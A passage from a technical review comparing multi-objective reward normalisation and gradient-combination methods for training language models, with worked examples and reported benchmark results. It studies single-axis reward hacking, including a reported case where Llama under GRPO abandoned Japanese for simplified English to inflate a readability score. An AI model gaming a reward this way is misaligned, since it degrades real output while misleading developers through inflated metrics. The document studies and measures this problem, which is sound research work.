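Theorem 2 no longer guarantees a non-negative correlation when there are more than two axes. Suppose accuracy has a correlation of −0.6 with brevity and −0.6 with readability, while brevity and readability are uncorrelated. For accuracy, $Z$ is −1.2, and for each of the others it is −0.6, so $Y$ is −2.4. Accuracy's correlation with the advantage is then

$$\frac{1-1.2}{\sqrt{3-2.4}}=-0.26$$

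The correlation is 0.52 for both brevity and readability. A small step $\tau$ lowers accuracy by $0.2\tau$ and raises brevity and readability by $0.4\tau$ each, measured in units of each axis's spread. Normalising makes the spreads equal, but brevity and readability together now outweigh accuracy.

In general, the update pushes against an axis when its correlations with the others add up to less than −1. That means an average correlation below −0.5 with three axes, −0.25 with five and −0.1 with eleven, so weaker conflicts are enough as designers add rewards. This matters most for a primary reward such as correctness, which may compete with several auxiliary rewards for the same limited length. Raising the primary reward's weight helps. In this example, the update pushes accuracy up whenever its weight is above 1.2. Ichihara and colleagues list the lack of tests on real tasks with three or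 more objectives as a limitation.

### Quantiles and decorrelation

In *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPO because dividing by the standard deviation can concentrate most of a group's advantage on one response, and because adding the axes ignores the correlations between them. Their method, RDPO, addresses each problem in a separate step. They developed it at the Chinese company Meituan to train its language model LongCat-Flash.

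**Quantile normalisation.** This step replaces subtraction and division. For each axis, the software sorts the group's scores from lowest to highest and compresses the gaps between neighbours:

$$g_j=\log\left(1+\frac{r_{j+1}-r_j}{\beta\,\sigma_{\text{global}}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{global}}$ is the interquartile range of that reward over the whole batch (the distance from the 25th to the 75th percentile), and $\beta$ controls the compression. The software divides each gap by the sum of the gaps, spaces the responses between 0 and 1 by the results, and converts each position to the matching point on a standard normal distribution. A position of 0.5 becomes 0, and a position of 0.84 becomes about 1. Positions of exactly 0 or 1 would give infinite scores, so the lowest and highest responses must be slightly inside the range.

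Quantile normalisation largely solves the problem of outliers. Suppose four responses score 0, 1, 2 and 100 on one axis. Under ordinary normalisation, the outlier shrinks the gap between the first and third to 0.05. Quantile normalisation puts them 0.62 apart if $\beta\sigma_{\text{global}}$ is 1 and the end positions are 1/8 and 7/8.

Quantile normalisation also removes the extra weight that ordinary normalisation gives to rare outcomes. In a group of eight responses, ordinary normalisation produces a gap between success and failure of 3.02 when one response succeeds and 2 when four do. Quantile normalisation produces the same gap in both cases, because all the failures share the lowest position and all the successes share the highest.

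But tiny differences remain a problem because the gaps always add up to 1 after the division, so readability scores of 1.00 to 1.03 still fill the whole range. In the group where MO-GRPO gave an accurate translation −0.34 and an inaccurate one 0.34, quantile normalisation with the same end positions would give both zero. That is better than favouring the inaccurate translation, but GRPO correctly favoured the accurate one.

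Bai and colleagues measure concentration as the largest share of a group's total absolute advantage that belongs to one response, and report that their method lowers it in all four kinds of task they trained on. For yes-or-no rewards, this evidence is weaker than it looks. If a group's advantages add up to zero and only one response succeeds, that response holds exactly half of the total absolute advantage. Any reduction below half must come from advantages that no longer add up to zero, and much of that reduction is a change of baseline.

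The second step, **whitening**, transforms the normalised scores so that the axes are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The software keeps a running estimate $\Sigma$ of the covariances between the axes, multiplies each response's list of scores by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, and sums the results. Whitening begins after five training steps, when the estimate has had time to settle. Each kind of task uses only the rewards that apply to it, and batch normalisation follows, as in GDPO.

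For two axes with equal variance and correlation $c$, the matrix calculation reduces to

$$A=\frac{A_1+A_2}{\sqrt{1+c}}$$

When a group has two rewards with equal variance, the sum of the whitened rewards is the plain sum multiplied by a constant. Whitening therefore cannot break ties or reorder the responses in that group. It only changes how much one kind of task counts relative to another. Three of the four kinds of task in the LongCat-Flash training have just two rewards (for example, correctness and length in maths), so whitening can affect the trade-off between them only to the extent that their variances differ.

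With three axes, whitening does change the direction of the update. In the example with correlations of −0.6, −0.6 and 0, accuracy's correlation with the advantage rises from −0.26 to 0.11, while the other two fall from 0.52 to 0.31. More generally, suppose accuracy has the same correlation with both other axes, and these are uncorrelated with each other. Whitening then lowers the correlation below which the update pushes against accuracy from −0.5 to −0.67. Since the correlation cannot be lower than −0.71, whitening removes most of the problem in this case.

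Whitening also reduces double counting. If two of three axes have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and none with the third, their weights fall from 1 to 0.73 while the third stays at 1. If the two axes conflict, with a correlation of −0.9, whitening instead multiplies their combined score by 3.2, although most of what remains after they cancel may be noise. Because $\Sigma$ is an average over many prompts, it may not match the correlations on any particular prompt.

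A smaller model trained with RDPO scored 83.6 on IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following, compared with 78.6 with GDPO and 76.5 with GRPO. With either of RDPO's two steps alone, it scored about 81.5. RDPO also beat GDPO on five of the other six benchmarks, mostly by less than two points. On creative writing, the model scored 21.5 with RDPO, compared with 24.0 with GDPO and 30.1 before this training.

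On the full LongCat-Flash model, RDPO beat GRPO by 10.3 points on the hard prompts of the ArenaHard benchmark and by 6.5 on its creative ones, with mixed results in maths and coding. Bai and colleagues did not train the full model with GDPO, so this comparison doesn't show what the two new steps add to separate normalisation. They also report no response lengths for either model, although length was a reward in three of the four kinds of task. The results are evidence of better overall performance, but they don't show whether one reward gained at the expense of another.

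### Changing only the denominator

CorrGRPO, by Hu and colleagues, takes a different approach. It adds the raw weighted rewards and subtracts the group's mean, as GRPO does, but then divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between axes:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\sum_{l}\sum_{m}\hat\rho_{lm}}}$$

Here $R_i$ is the total reward of response $i$, and $\hat\rho_{lm}$ is the correlation between axes $l$ and $m$ in the group. Each axis has a correlation of 1 with itself, so two uncorrelated axes give a denominator of 1.41. Two identical axes give a denominator of 2, so duplicating a reward doesn't double the advantage. An axis with no variation in the group counts as zero.

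The denominator no longer depends on the size of the spreads, so in most cases GRPO's amplification of tiny differences disappears. If every answer in a group is correct and the brevity scores differ by a few thousandths, only one axis varies, so the denominator is 1 and the advantages stay at a few thousandths. In the group with readability from 1.00 to 1.03, the accurate translations get about 2.15 and the inaccurate ones about −2.15. The amplification returns only when two axes cancel almost perfectly, because the denominator then approaches zero.

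The drawback is that units matter again, so multiplying one reward by ten multiplies its influence by ten. CorrGRPO only rescales GRPO's advantages within each group, so ties remain and an axis with a wide spread can still push down one with a narrow spread.

Hu and colleagues report that CorrGRPO improved coding, tool use and agent security. They trained coding models of four sizes with seven rewards, and CorrGRPO had the highest average pass rate over four benchmarks at every size. For the largest model, with seven billion parameters, the average was 51.5 per cent under CorrGRPO, 48.9 under GDPO and 47.3 under GRPO. Running without errors was also one of the rewards, but on the main benchmark only 80.7 per cent of this model's programs did so under CorrGRPO, compared with 85.5 per cent under GRPO. The agent results for a model with three billion parameters show a similar trade-off. It completed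 95 per cent of ordinary tasks under CorrGRPO and 52 per cent under GRPO, but successful attacks rose from none under GRPO to 1.5 per cent. The gain in completed tasks was probably worth that increase, but the test included only 21 ordinary tasks.

It is also unclear how much of the gain in coding comes from the correlations. The largest weight on any of the seven rewards was 0.6, so no axis had a spread above about 0.32. Unless some rewards conflict, CorrGRPO's advantages are less than a third the size of GRPO's. Smaller advantages strengthen the penalty for drifting from the reference model relative to the rewards. They may also slow the loss of variety in the model's responses, and Hu and colleagues suggest this slower loss as a reason for the better results. Training with GRPO's advantages divided by a constant would help separate the effect of smaller advantages from that of the correlations.

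Hu and colleagues also combined the methods by using the correlation-based denominator in GDPO's batch step. This multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it should make little difference, and the measured changes were small. The pass rate on the main coding benchmark rose from 16.2 to 17.1 per cent, while the average over the four benchmarks fell from 48.9 to 48.2.

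## Can a multi-dimensional advantage reject single-axis hacking?

MO-GRPO and GDPO keep the axes separate only while normalising them. With General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL), Umer and colleagues go further, arguing that a multi-dimensional advantage can reject a response that exploits one axis at the expense of the others, whereas a scalar reward would have to favour it.

### How GPRL scores a response

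An ordinary reward model gives each response a grade. GPRL instead uses a General Preference Model, which compares responses in pairs. The model turns each response into a point in each of $k$ planes (two-dimensional subspaces), and each plane acts as one axis of the reward. Umer and colleagues use three. If response $i$ has coordinates $(x_i,y_i)$ in plane $l$, its score against response $j$ is

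$$s_l(i,j)=y_i x_j-x_i y_j=d_i d_j\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j)$$

where $d$ is a point's distance from the origin and $\theta$ is its angle. Response $i$ therefore wins in that plane if it lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from $j$. Swapping the two responses flips the sign.

The model multiplies each plane's score by a positive weight $\lambda_l$, adds the results, and applies a logistic function to the total to get the probability that $i$ beats $j$. The weights depend on the prompt, so safety could count for more in a question about medicines than in a request for a poem.

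During training, GPRL samples eight responses to a prompt. In each plane, it scores every response against each of the other seven and averages those seven scores. It then follows GDPO but skips the batch step. If $A_l$ is a response's normalised score on axis $l$, the response's advantage is the weighted sum $A=\sum_l\lambda_l A_l$.

### Proposition 2

The formal claim compares two responses in the same group, one balanced and one that exploits axis $m$. Write $A_l^*$ for the balanced response's normalised score on axis $l$ and $A_l^\dagger$ for the exploit's. The exploit scores higher on axis $m$ and lower on every other axis. Proposition 2 states that if

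$$\sum_{l\neq m}\lambda_l\,(A_l^*-A_l^\dagger)>\lambda_m\,(A_m^\dagger-A_m^*)$$

then the exploit has the lower total advantage. The proof subtracts one total from the other. Call the right-hand side $H$, the weighted gain on the exploited axis, and the left-hand side $D$, the weighted losses on the rest. The difference in total advantage is

$$A^\dagger-A^*=H-D$$

which is negative when $D$ exceeds $H$.

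Suppose there are three axes, each with a weight of 1, and the exploit scores 2 points higher than the balanced response on one of them. If it scores 0.8 lower on each of the other two, it loses 1.6 points there and its total is still 0.4 higher. If it scores 1.2 lower on each, it loses 2.4 points and its total is 0.4 lower.

### Why the proposition proves less than it seems to

The difference in advantage is exactly $H-D$, so the proposition's condition is equivalent to its conclusion. An exploit whose weighted losses exceed its weighted gain has a lower weighted sum by definition. The proposition doesn't establish how often this happens in training. Umer and colleagues say that normalising each axis makes the condition likely to hold, but they do not prove it.

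If the training reward is a scalar that simply sums the three scores, an exploit that gains 2 on one score and loses 1.2 on each of the others has a total 0.4 lower than the balanced response. GRPO's advantage rises with the total, so GRPO would also rank the balanced response higher.

The contrast with scalar rewards assumes that the scalar scores the exploit above the balanced response, while GPRL's weighted sum does the reverse. Umer and colleagues show that GRPO favours the exploit under such a scalar, but GPRL also favours the exploit when its own weighted sum scores it higher.

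Even when GPRL ranks the exploit lower, the update may still make it more common. Suppose the balanced response scores −0.5, 1.5 and 1.5 on the three axes, and the exploit scores 1.5, 0.3 and 0.3. The totals, 2.5 and 2.1, are both positive, so the update raises the probability of both responses, although the balanced one's rises faster.

Normalising each axis separately can also produce the pattern it is supposed to prevent, in which one axis rises while the others fall. Suppose the correlation between safety and directness is −0.9, and fluency has a correlation of −0.2 with both. For safety and for directness, the correlations with the other two axes add up to −1.1, and an equally weighted axis starts to fall when this sum drops below −1. A small step of size $\tau$ therefore raises fluency by $0.6\tau$ and lowers safety and directness by $0.1\tau$ each, in units of each axis's spread. This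 happens because safety and directness largely cancel out in the combined advantage, leaving it to depend mostly on fluency.

### What remains of the defence

Normalising each axis limits how much it can add to the total. In a group of eight, two responses can differ by at most 4 on a normalised axis. With equal weights, an exploit that loses more than 4 in total on the other axes cannot win, however extreme its score on the exploited axis. A raw sum of unbounded scores has no such limit. MO-GRPO and GDPO also have this limit, so it comes from the normalisation, not the preference model.

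The preference model also scales each response's full list of coordinates to length 1, which keeps every pairwise score between −1 and 1. A policy therefore cannot raise its score on one axis indefinitely. Designers could get the same protection from a scalar reward model by limiting its output to a fixed range.

GPRL's axes come from a learned preference model, which can pick up qualities for which nobody has written a reward. This helps with open-ended tasks, but the designers don't choose the axes. The training data record which response won overall, not which was safer or more accurate, so names such as "safety against directness" are rough descriptions added afterwards. Normalising also changes the effective weights, as it does in MO-GRPO, so GPRL's ranking of two responses can differ from the preference model's.

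Preferences are intransitive if A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No fixed scalar score can represent this cycle, because the score would have to fall at each step and still end where it began. The preference model can represent it in a single plane. If B, A and C lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees on a circle of radius 1, the margin of each win in the cycle is 0.87.

Much of this structure disappears when GPRL averages over the group. In a group with one each of A, B and C, every response wins once and loses once, so all three advantages are zero. Adding a second copy of B changes the average scores to 0.29 for A, 0 for each B and −0.29 for C. A now scores highest because it beats B, the most common response. A fixed scalar would rank the three in the same order whatever the group contained.

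This may help against an exploit that beats the current responses but loses to something else in the sample. But if A becomes common, C gains the advantage, and then B does, so the policy could keep moving around the cycle. Intransitivity also doesn't protect against an exploit that beats every alternative.

GPRL scored higher on benchmarks than GRPO with a scalar reward model, and the full method includes a monitor that adjusts the weights during training, but neither fact strengthens Proposition 2.

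### Keeping the axes apart until the gradient

The trainer can separate the axes more thoroughly by computing one gradient for each, the direction in parameter space that raises that axis's average reward fastest. If it then adds the gradients, the result is the same as adding the advantages first, apart from the effects of clipping, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. Separate gradients help only if the trainer combines them in some other way.

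Suppose a policy has two parameters, and its gradient is $(3,0)$ for accuracy and $(-1,1)$ for readability. A small step changes each axis in proportion to the step's inner product with that axis's gradient. The two gradients sum to $(2,1)$, whose inner product is $6$ with the accuracy gradient and $-2+1=-1$ with the readability gradient. A small step along the sum therefore raises accuracy and lowers readability.

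**Multiple-gradient descent.** The Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012, takes weighted averages of the gradients and picks the shortest one:

$$\min_{\alpha}\Bigl\|\sum_i\alpha_i g_i\Bigr\|^2\quad\text{with}\quad\alpha_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

In the example, the weights are 0.29 and 0.71 and the shortest average is $(0.18, 0.71)$. Its inner product with either gradient is 0.53, so both axes improve.

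This works for any number of axes. If the shortest average's inner product with some gradient were smaller than the average's squared length, shifting a little weight to that gradient would make the average shorter, which is a contradiction. Each inner product is therefore at least the squared length. *AWM-VLA* (2026) uses this property to balance three objectives in a model that turns images and instructions into actions. If the shortest average is zero, no direction improves every axis at once, and the policy is *Pareto stationary*.

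Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that MGDA improves all the axes it gives weight to at the same rate. They regard this as a weakness because an axis that has nearly finished improving holds back the others. For example, the gradients $(10,0)$ and $(0,1)$ do not conflict, but their shortest weighted average is $(0.10,0.99)$, so almost the whole step goes to the axis with the small gradient.

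Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, before looking for the shortest average. Axes with longer gradients then improve faster, and all axes are still guaranteed to improve. A version with user preferences instead takes a weighted sum of the gradients scaled to length 1, so it no longer has this guarantee. With weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for readability, the update in the example would lower readability.

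PCGrad, a gradient projection method from 2020, changes two gradients only when they conflict, meaning their inner product is negative. It removes from each the part that points against the other, then adds the results. Here the accuracy gradient becomes $(1.5,1.5)$ and the readability gradient becomes $(0,1)$, for a total of $(1.5,2.5)$. With two axes, both improve unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

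*AMPED* (2025) explains that, with more than two axes, PCGrad goes through the gradients in random order and projects each one against the others in turn. The modified gradient can still interfere with the other objectives, although *AMPED* says it is guaranteed not to. If the second and third gradients conflict, removing the first gradient's conflict with the third can bring back its conflict with the second.

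*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same projection when two rewards have equal priority. When one reward is primary, it leaves that reward's gradient unchanged and projects only the secondary reward's gradient. This protects the primary reward but not the secondary. If accuracy is primary, the total in the example is $(3,1)$, and readability falls faster than under the plain sum.

The table shows how fast each axis changes for a small step of the same length in each direction:

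| Combination | Direction | Accuracy | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (2, 1) | 2.68 | −0.45 |
| MGDA | (0.18, 0.71) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| GAPO, dividing by length | (0.15, 0.35) | 1.15 | 0.54 |
| PCGrad | (1.5, 2.5) | 1.54 | 0.34 |
| Projection with accuracy as primary | (3, 1) | 2.85 | −0.63 |

### Limits of the guarantee

All these results describe an infinitely small step along exact gradients. *MCPDisCo* (2026), which applies projection to an agent's reasoning and action rewards, cautions that the method doesn't guarantee steady improvement with finite steps, regularisation or noisy gradient estimates. *AWM-VLA* goes further than its small-step argument supports when it concludes that adding one of its objectives never reduces accuracy. Noise is a particular problem for GRPO, which estimates its gradients from a few sampled responses. *On the Plasticity and Stability for Post-Training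 Large Language Models* (2026) argues that projecting such noisy gradients can discard useful exploration, and models the gradients as probability distributions instead.

The optimiser can also undo the guarantee. Most language-model training uses Adam or a variant of it, which rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient. On the first step, this makes every parameter move by about the same amount. In the example, MGDA's direction $(0.18,0.71)$ would become $(1,1)$, whose inner product with the readability gradient is zero, so the guaranteed improvement in readability would disappear.

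A deeper limitation is that these methods block trade-offs between objectives whether or not they are worthwhile. In the earlier example, the policy chooses between a brief guess and a proper attempt at a problem. Once it has stopped producing useless responses, it can become more correct only by becoming less brief. The gradients for correctness and brevity then point in opposite directions, so both MGDA and PCGrad give an update of zero. This stops guessing from taking over, but a policy that already guesses 60 per cent of the time would also keep doing so at that rate, even if the designers care almost entirely about correctness.

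Separate gradients also take a lot of compute and memory. Each gradient needs its own backward pass through the network, and storing it takes about 14 gigabytes for a model with seven billion parameters at two bytes per number. GAPO saves memory by using only the last layer's gradients to choose the weights. But gradients that agree in the last layer may conflict in other layers, so the guarantee no longer covers the whole model.

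### Tests of gradient methods on language models

GAPO's own experiments are encouraging. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to be helpful and harmless. On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the model started with scores of 2.33 for helpfulness and 1.78 for harmlessness. Ordinary MGDA raised them to 7.34 and 5.94, and GAPO raised them to 7.48 and 7.92. By contrast, a run labelled as optimising helpfulness reached 9.52 for helpfulness, but its harmlessness score fell to −11.77.

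*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) reports a broader test with less favourable results. It compares nine ways of combining rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity in maths, including MGDA and three other gradient-level methods. A run counted as showing interference if one objective fell well below its peak while another improved. This happened in 19 of 30 runs, and the objective that fell was always accuracy.

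On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, MGDA lost 0.42 from its peak accuracy, compared with 0.14 for a fixed weighted sum. But on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the weighted sum lost 0.20, while MGDA and the other gradient methods improved all three objectives. These comparisons come from single runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but they show that the guarantee doesn't hold reliably in real training.

Lu and Jiang found interference even when the gradients did not strongly conflict, so gradient conflict does not explain the damage well. They also tracked the covariance between each reward and the combined score, whose sign determines whether a small step raises or lowers that reward. When they trained the Qwen2.5 model on the weighted sum, the covariance for accuracy was negative on almost none of the training prompts, yet test accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36. Training on accuracy alone ended at 0.54, so general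 instability can't account for most of the drop. A method that checks only whether the next small step helps every axis would have had little to correct.

Changing the weights worked better in this case. Lu and Jiang raised the weight of a reward whenever its covariance with the advantage fell below a target. With the highest target, accuracy fell from its peak by 0.101 instead of 0.149. By then accuracy held 74 per cent of the total weight, and conciseness had dropped from 0.96 to 0.86.

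Projection may also achieve little if the gradients don't conflict, as Fang and colleagues found when they trained a four-billion-parameter model on helpfulness and harmlessness. The model scored 5.21 and 6.71 with projection alone, and 5.19 and 6.70 when the gradients were simply added. They recorded no conflicts in either run, so projection never took effect and the small differences in score must be chance.

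Most of ORPG's improvement came from rebalancing gradients that already pointed in similar directions. Even then, a long gradient can dominate a short one. ORPG moves the sum part of the way towards a version in which the gradients contribute more equally, while keeping the sum's length. With the default setting, a length ratio of 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1 in that version. Rebalancing raised the scores to 5.56 and 6.86, and adding projection raised them to 5.59 and 6.90. Both scores came from learned models, so the gains are in proxy reward and may not carry over to the true reward.

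In maths, ORPG ended about one percentage point more accurate than the starting model, with responses 19 per cent shorter. GRPO, GDPO and a related method all lost accuracy. However, ORPG also rewarded brevity only among correct responses, which by itself removes the incentive to give short wrong answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gradient combination contributed. The experiments cover only two rewards, so they don't test whether the method works when a primary reward competes with many others.

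### Keeping separate policies

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* carries the separation further still. Its method, PRISM, trains one *positive policy* for each reward and a single *negative policy* for responses that do badly on any of them. It combines them whenever the model picks a token. If $z_k$ is the list of token scores from the positive policy for reward $k$, and $z^-$ is the list from the negative policy, the combined scores are

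$$z=\sum_k\alpha_k z_k-\gamma z^-,\qquad\sum_k\alpha_k-\gamma=1$$

A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The designers can change the weights $\alpha_k$ after training if they find that the original balance was wrong. On a tool-calling benchmark, when one policy had a weight of 0.55 and the other two had 0.25 each, the combination achieved the best result on whichever reward had the larger weight.

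In theory, though, mixing the positive policies is equivalent to mixing the rewards. The ideal positive policy for reward $R_k$ is the reference policy multiplied by $e^{R_k/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Raising each policy to the power $\alpha_k$ and multiplying them gives

$$\prod_k e^{\alpha_k R_k/\beta}=e^{(\alpha_1R_1+\dots+\alpha_NR_N)/\beta}$$

which is the factor for a weighted sum of the rewards. The same exploit therefore wins under the same weights. (Combining the policies token by token is also only an approximation to combining the probabilities of whole responses.)

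Under the plain sum, the earlier exploit, with a gain of 2 and two losses of 0.8, scored 0.4 higher than a response with advantages of 0 on all three axes. PRISM's negative policy could reverse this ranking. PRISM trains that policy by converting each reward's normalised advantage to a number between 0 and 1 and taking their geometric mean, which is low if any one of them is low. The exploit gets 0.44 and the other response 0.50, so the negative policy favours the exploit more, and subtracting that policy counts against it. Whether the penalty is large enough to reverse the ranking depends on $\gamma$, which was only 0.05 in the experiments. Removing the negative policy lowered tool-calling accuracy modestly, from 36.2 to 34.8 per cent on one measure.

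The separation is also incomplete. To save memory, the policies share one network and differ only in a short learned prefix. Every positive policy updates the shared network, so their gradients can still conflict there. But when Lu and Jiang trained a model on conciseness alone, its accuracy fell to zero, so a fully separate brevity policy might contribute little except short wrong answers. PRISM reduces this risk by sampling its training responses from the combined policy.

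PRISM's gains over GDPO vary with the model. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained with PRISM gave correct and properly formatted answers 28 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent under GDPO. For a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures were 29 and 27 per cent. The claimed overall lead of 8.0 points for a smaller Qwen model depends on an average that doesn't match its component scores. Those scores imply a lead of about 2.6 points.

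PRISM didn't eliminate the trade-off between rewards. In the three-billion-parameter model, correct formatting on GPQA rose from 48 to 88 per cent while accuracy fell from 33.9 to 31.9 per cent. Accuracy fell further, to 29.9 per cent, under both GDPO and the GRPO sum. But PRISM's combined model needs all its policies whenever it runs. With three rewards there are four policies, so each token takes roughly four times as much computation, although running them in parallel keeps the delay close to that of a single model.

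## Has per-axis normalisation reduced the damage in experiments?

An experiment can show that MO-GRPO or GDPO reduces the damage only if GRPO does some damage in it. Ideally, it would also measure the outcome with a score not used in training. Only some of the published tests meet both conditions. The inventors of the two methods ran most of the tests, using language models with eight billion parameters or fewer. In several of them, GRPO improves every reward, so the results compare how well the methods learn but provide little evidence about single-axis hacking.

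### A bandit with one very noisy reward

MO-GRPO's simplest test is a multi-armed bandit, in which the policy repeatedly picks one of several options ("arms") and receives a random reward. Ichihara and colleagues used 50 arms, each with a quality $\mu$ drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Picking an arm pays three rewards:

$$R_1=\mu+10\,\varepsilon_1,\qquad R_2=\mu+\varepsilon_2-0.1R_1,\qquad R_3=\mu+0.1\,\varepsilon_3$$

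where each $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. With groups of eight and five random seeds, MO-GRPO found a better policy sooner than GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which learned $R_2$ and $R_3$ slowly or not at all.

This experiment tests robustness to noise, though, rather than reward hacking. The three rewards average $\mu$, $0.9\mu$ and $\mu$, so the same arm is best for all three, and no policy can raise one average by lowering another. GRPO struggles because the noise in $R_1$ drowns out the rest. Early on, when the policy picks arms roughly at random, a difference of 1 in quality moves the total reward by 2.9, against noise with a standard deviation of 9.1. In MO-GRPO's sum, the same difference counts for 1.63 against noise of 0.72, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about seven times higher. That is useful, but a lower weight on $R_1$ would also help.

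### Translation into Japanese and Chinese

The translation tests are closer to the problem. Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about three billion parameters each on translation data from 2021 to 2023 and tested them on data from 2024. For Japanese, the two rewards were BLEURT for translation quality and jReadability for ease of reading. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, compare each model's translations before and after training. Neither method used these comparisons in training, so they can serve as an imperfect substitute for the true reward.

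Each cell below gives BLEURT, then jReadability, then the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

| Model | Before | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 0.66, 0.70 | 0.62, 0.86, 66.0% | 0.67, 0.73, 68.4% | 0.69, 0.76, 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.67, 0.66 | 0.65, 0.74, 53.0% | 0.67, 0.66, 69.6% | 0.67, 0.67, 88.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.65, 0.67 | 0.60, 0.90, 35.6% | 0.63, 0.77, 42.6% | 0.66, 0.69, 68.8% |

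Llama trained with GRPO shows clear single-axis hacking. The sum of its two rewards rose from 1.32 to 1.50, but quality fell, and the judge preferred the untrained model in almost two-thirds of comparisons. Llama learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. When asked for easily readable Japanese, it returned a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and still 0.57 on BLEURT. MO-GRPO kept both scores slightly above their starting values, and the judge preferred its translations in more than two-thirds of comparisons.

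The results for the other two models are less clear. GRPO lowered BLEURT for both, but the judge still preferred the trained model, by a wide margin for Sarashina and a narrow one for Qwen. If the judge is right, the drop in BLEURT was worth accepting, though MO-GRPO produced better trade-offs. For Sarashina, MO-GRPO raised both scores, and its BLEURT of 0.69 was close to the 0.70 the model reached when trained on BLEURT alone.

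The size of some win rates is hard to explain. Qwen won 88.8 per cent of comparisons after MO-GRPO, although its readability had risen by only 0.01 and its BLEURT not at all. A win rate measures how often one translation is better, regardless of the margin, so many small improvements could produce this figure, but they would have to barely affect the two rewards. The lack of human evaluation, which Ichihara and colleagues list as a limitation, therefore matters here.

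The Chinese experiments used TRank instead of jReadability, with lower values meaning easier text. Llama's BLEURT fell from 0.69 to 0.62 under GRPO and to 0.60 under Dr. GRPO, while TRank improved from −2.44 to −2.98 and −3.15. GRPO won 33.2 per cent of comparisons and Dr. GRPO won 28.3 per cent. MO-GRPO raised BLEURT to 0.71, improved TRank slightly to −2.55 and won 71.7 per cent. The main failure was again writing in the wrong language. A language detector classed 14.7 per cent of the untrained model's output as not Chinese, compared with 68.7 per cent under GRPO, 70.7 per cent under Dr. GRPO and 5.6 per cent under MO-GRPO. Qwen did not have this problem and beat its untrained version with all three methods, winning 53.9 per cent of comparisons under GRPO, 62.4 per cent under Dr. GRPO and 68.1 per cent under MO-GRPO.

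**Larger groups made GRPO worse.** Ichihara and colleagues also trained Sarashina with different numbers of responses per prompt:

| Responses per prompt | GRPO: BLEURT, jReadability | MO-GRPO: BLEURT, jReadability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67, 0.77 | 0.68, 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.65, 0.83 | 0.69, 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.64, 0.87 | 0.69, 0.76 |

With two responses, GRPO raised the scores on both axes above the untrained model's 0.66 and 0.70, so there was no damage for MO-GRPO to prevent. The damage appeared as GRPO pushed readability higher.

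When MO-GRPO uses only two responses, normalising two different scores on an axis always gives 1 and −1. With two equally weighted axes, a response that is better on both gets an advantage of 2 and the other gets −2. If each response is better on one axis, the advantages cancel. Apart from ties on one axis, MO-GRPO therefore learns only from pairs in which one response is better on both. This was enough to achieve most of the gain it got with six responses.

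Larger models showed smaller effects. GRPO did no visible harm to Qwen2.5-7B, whose BLEURT stayed at 0.68 while readability rose from 0.66 to 0.69. On Llama3-8B, GRPO lowered BLEURT from 0.59 to 0.57 and raised readability from 0.89 to 0.92, while MO-GRPO raised BLEURT to 0.62 and left readability unchanged. Llama3-8B's scores before training were similar to those of the smaller Llama after hacking, so Llama3-8B may already have been answering in English quite often. Two models are too few to tell whether size itself makes a difference.

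### Two controls and what they imply about the cause

Two further experiments by Ichihara and colleagues show that the hacking can be reduced in more than one way. In one, they fixed each reward's scale before training, as described earlier, which worked almost as well as MO-GRPO.

Fixed rescaling amounts to a weighted sum with better weights. Rescaling by the spreads reported for Llama's Japanese translations would increase BLEURT's weight relative to jReadability by a factor of 2.4 to 3.4, depending on the kind of text. For its Chinese translations outside the news, the factor would be about 11 to 24. So the plain sum had given readability several times the influence of quality, probably without anyone intending it. A designer who looked at the spreads first could have corrected the weights by hand.

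The other control left the scale alone and repaired the readability reward. TRank can score text in many languages, and nothing in it requires a translation into Chinese to be Chinese. Ichihara and colleagues added a penalty of 10 whenever the detector classed the output as another language. The results for Llama were:

| | Not Chinese, no penalty | Not Chinese, with penalty | Win rate, no penalty | Win rate, with penalty |
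|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 1.2% | 28.3% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% | 71.7% | 74.0% |

The same detector was used to apply the penalty and to measure its effect, so the fall to 1.2 per cent might partly reflect text that the detector wrongly passes. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because MO-GRPO's lead over GRPO in win rate shrank from 38.5 points to 2.5 with the penalty in place.

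The readability axis still dominated GRPO in this test, since a penalty of 10 makes that axis vary even more. This dominance did little harm once the reward no longer favoured output in the wrong language, and BLEURT rose slightly, from 0.69 to 0.70. The hacking therefore needed both a faulty readability score and a scale that let this score outweigh BLEURT, and removing either stopped most of it.

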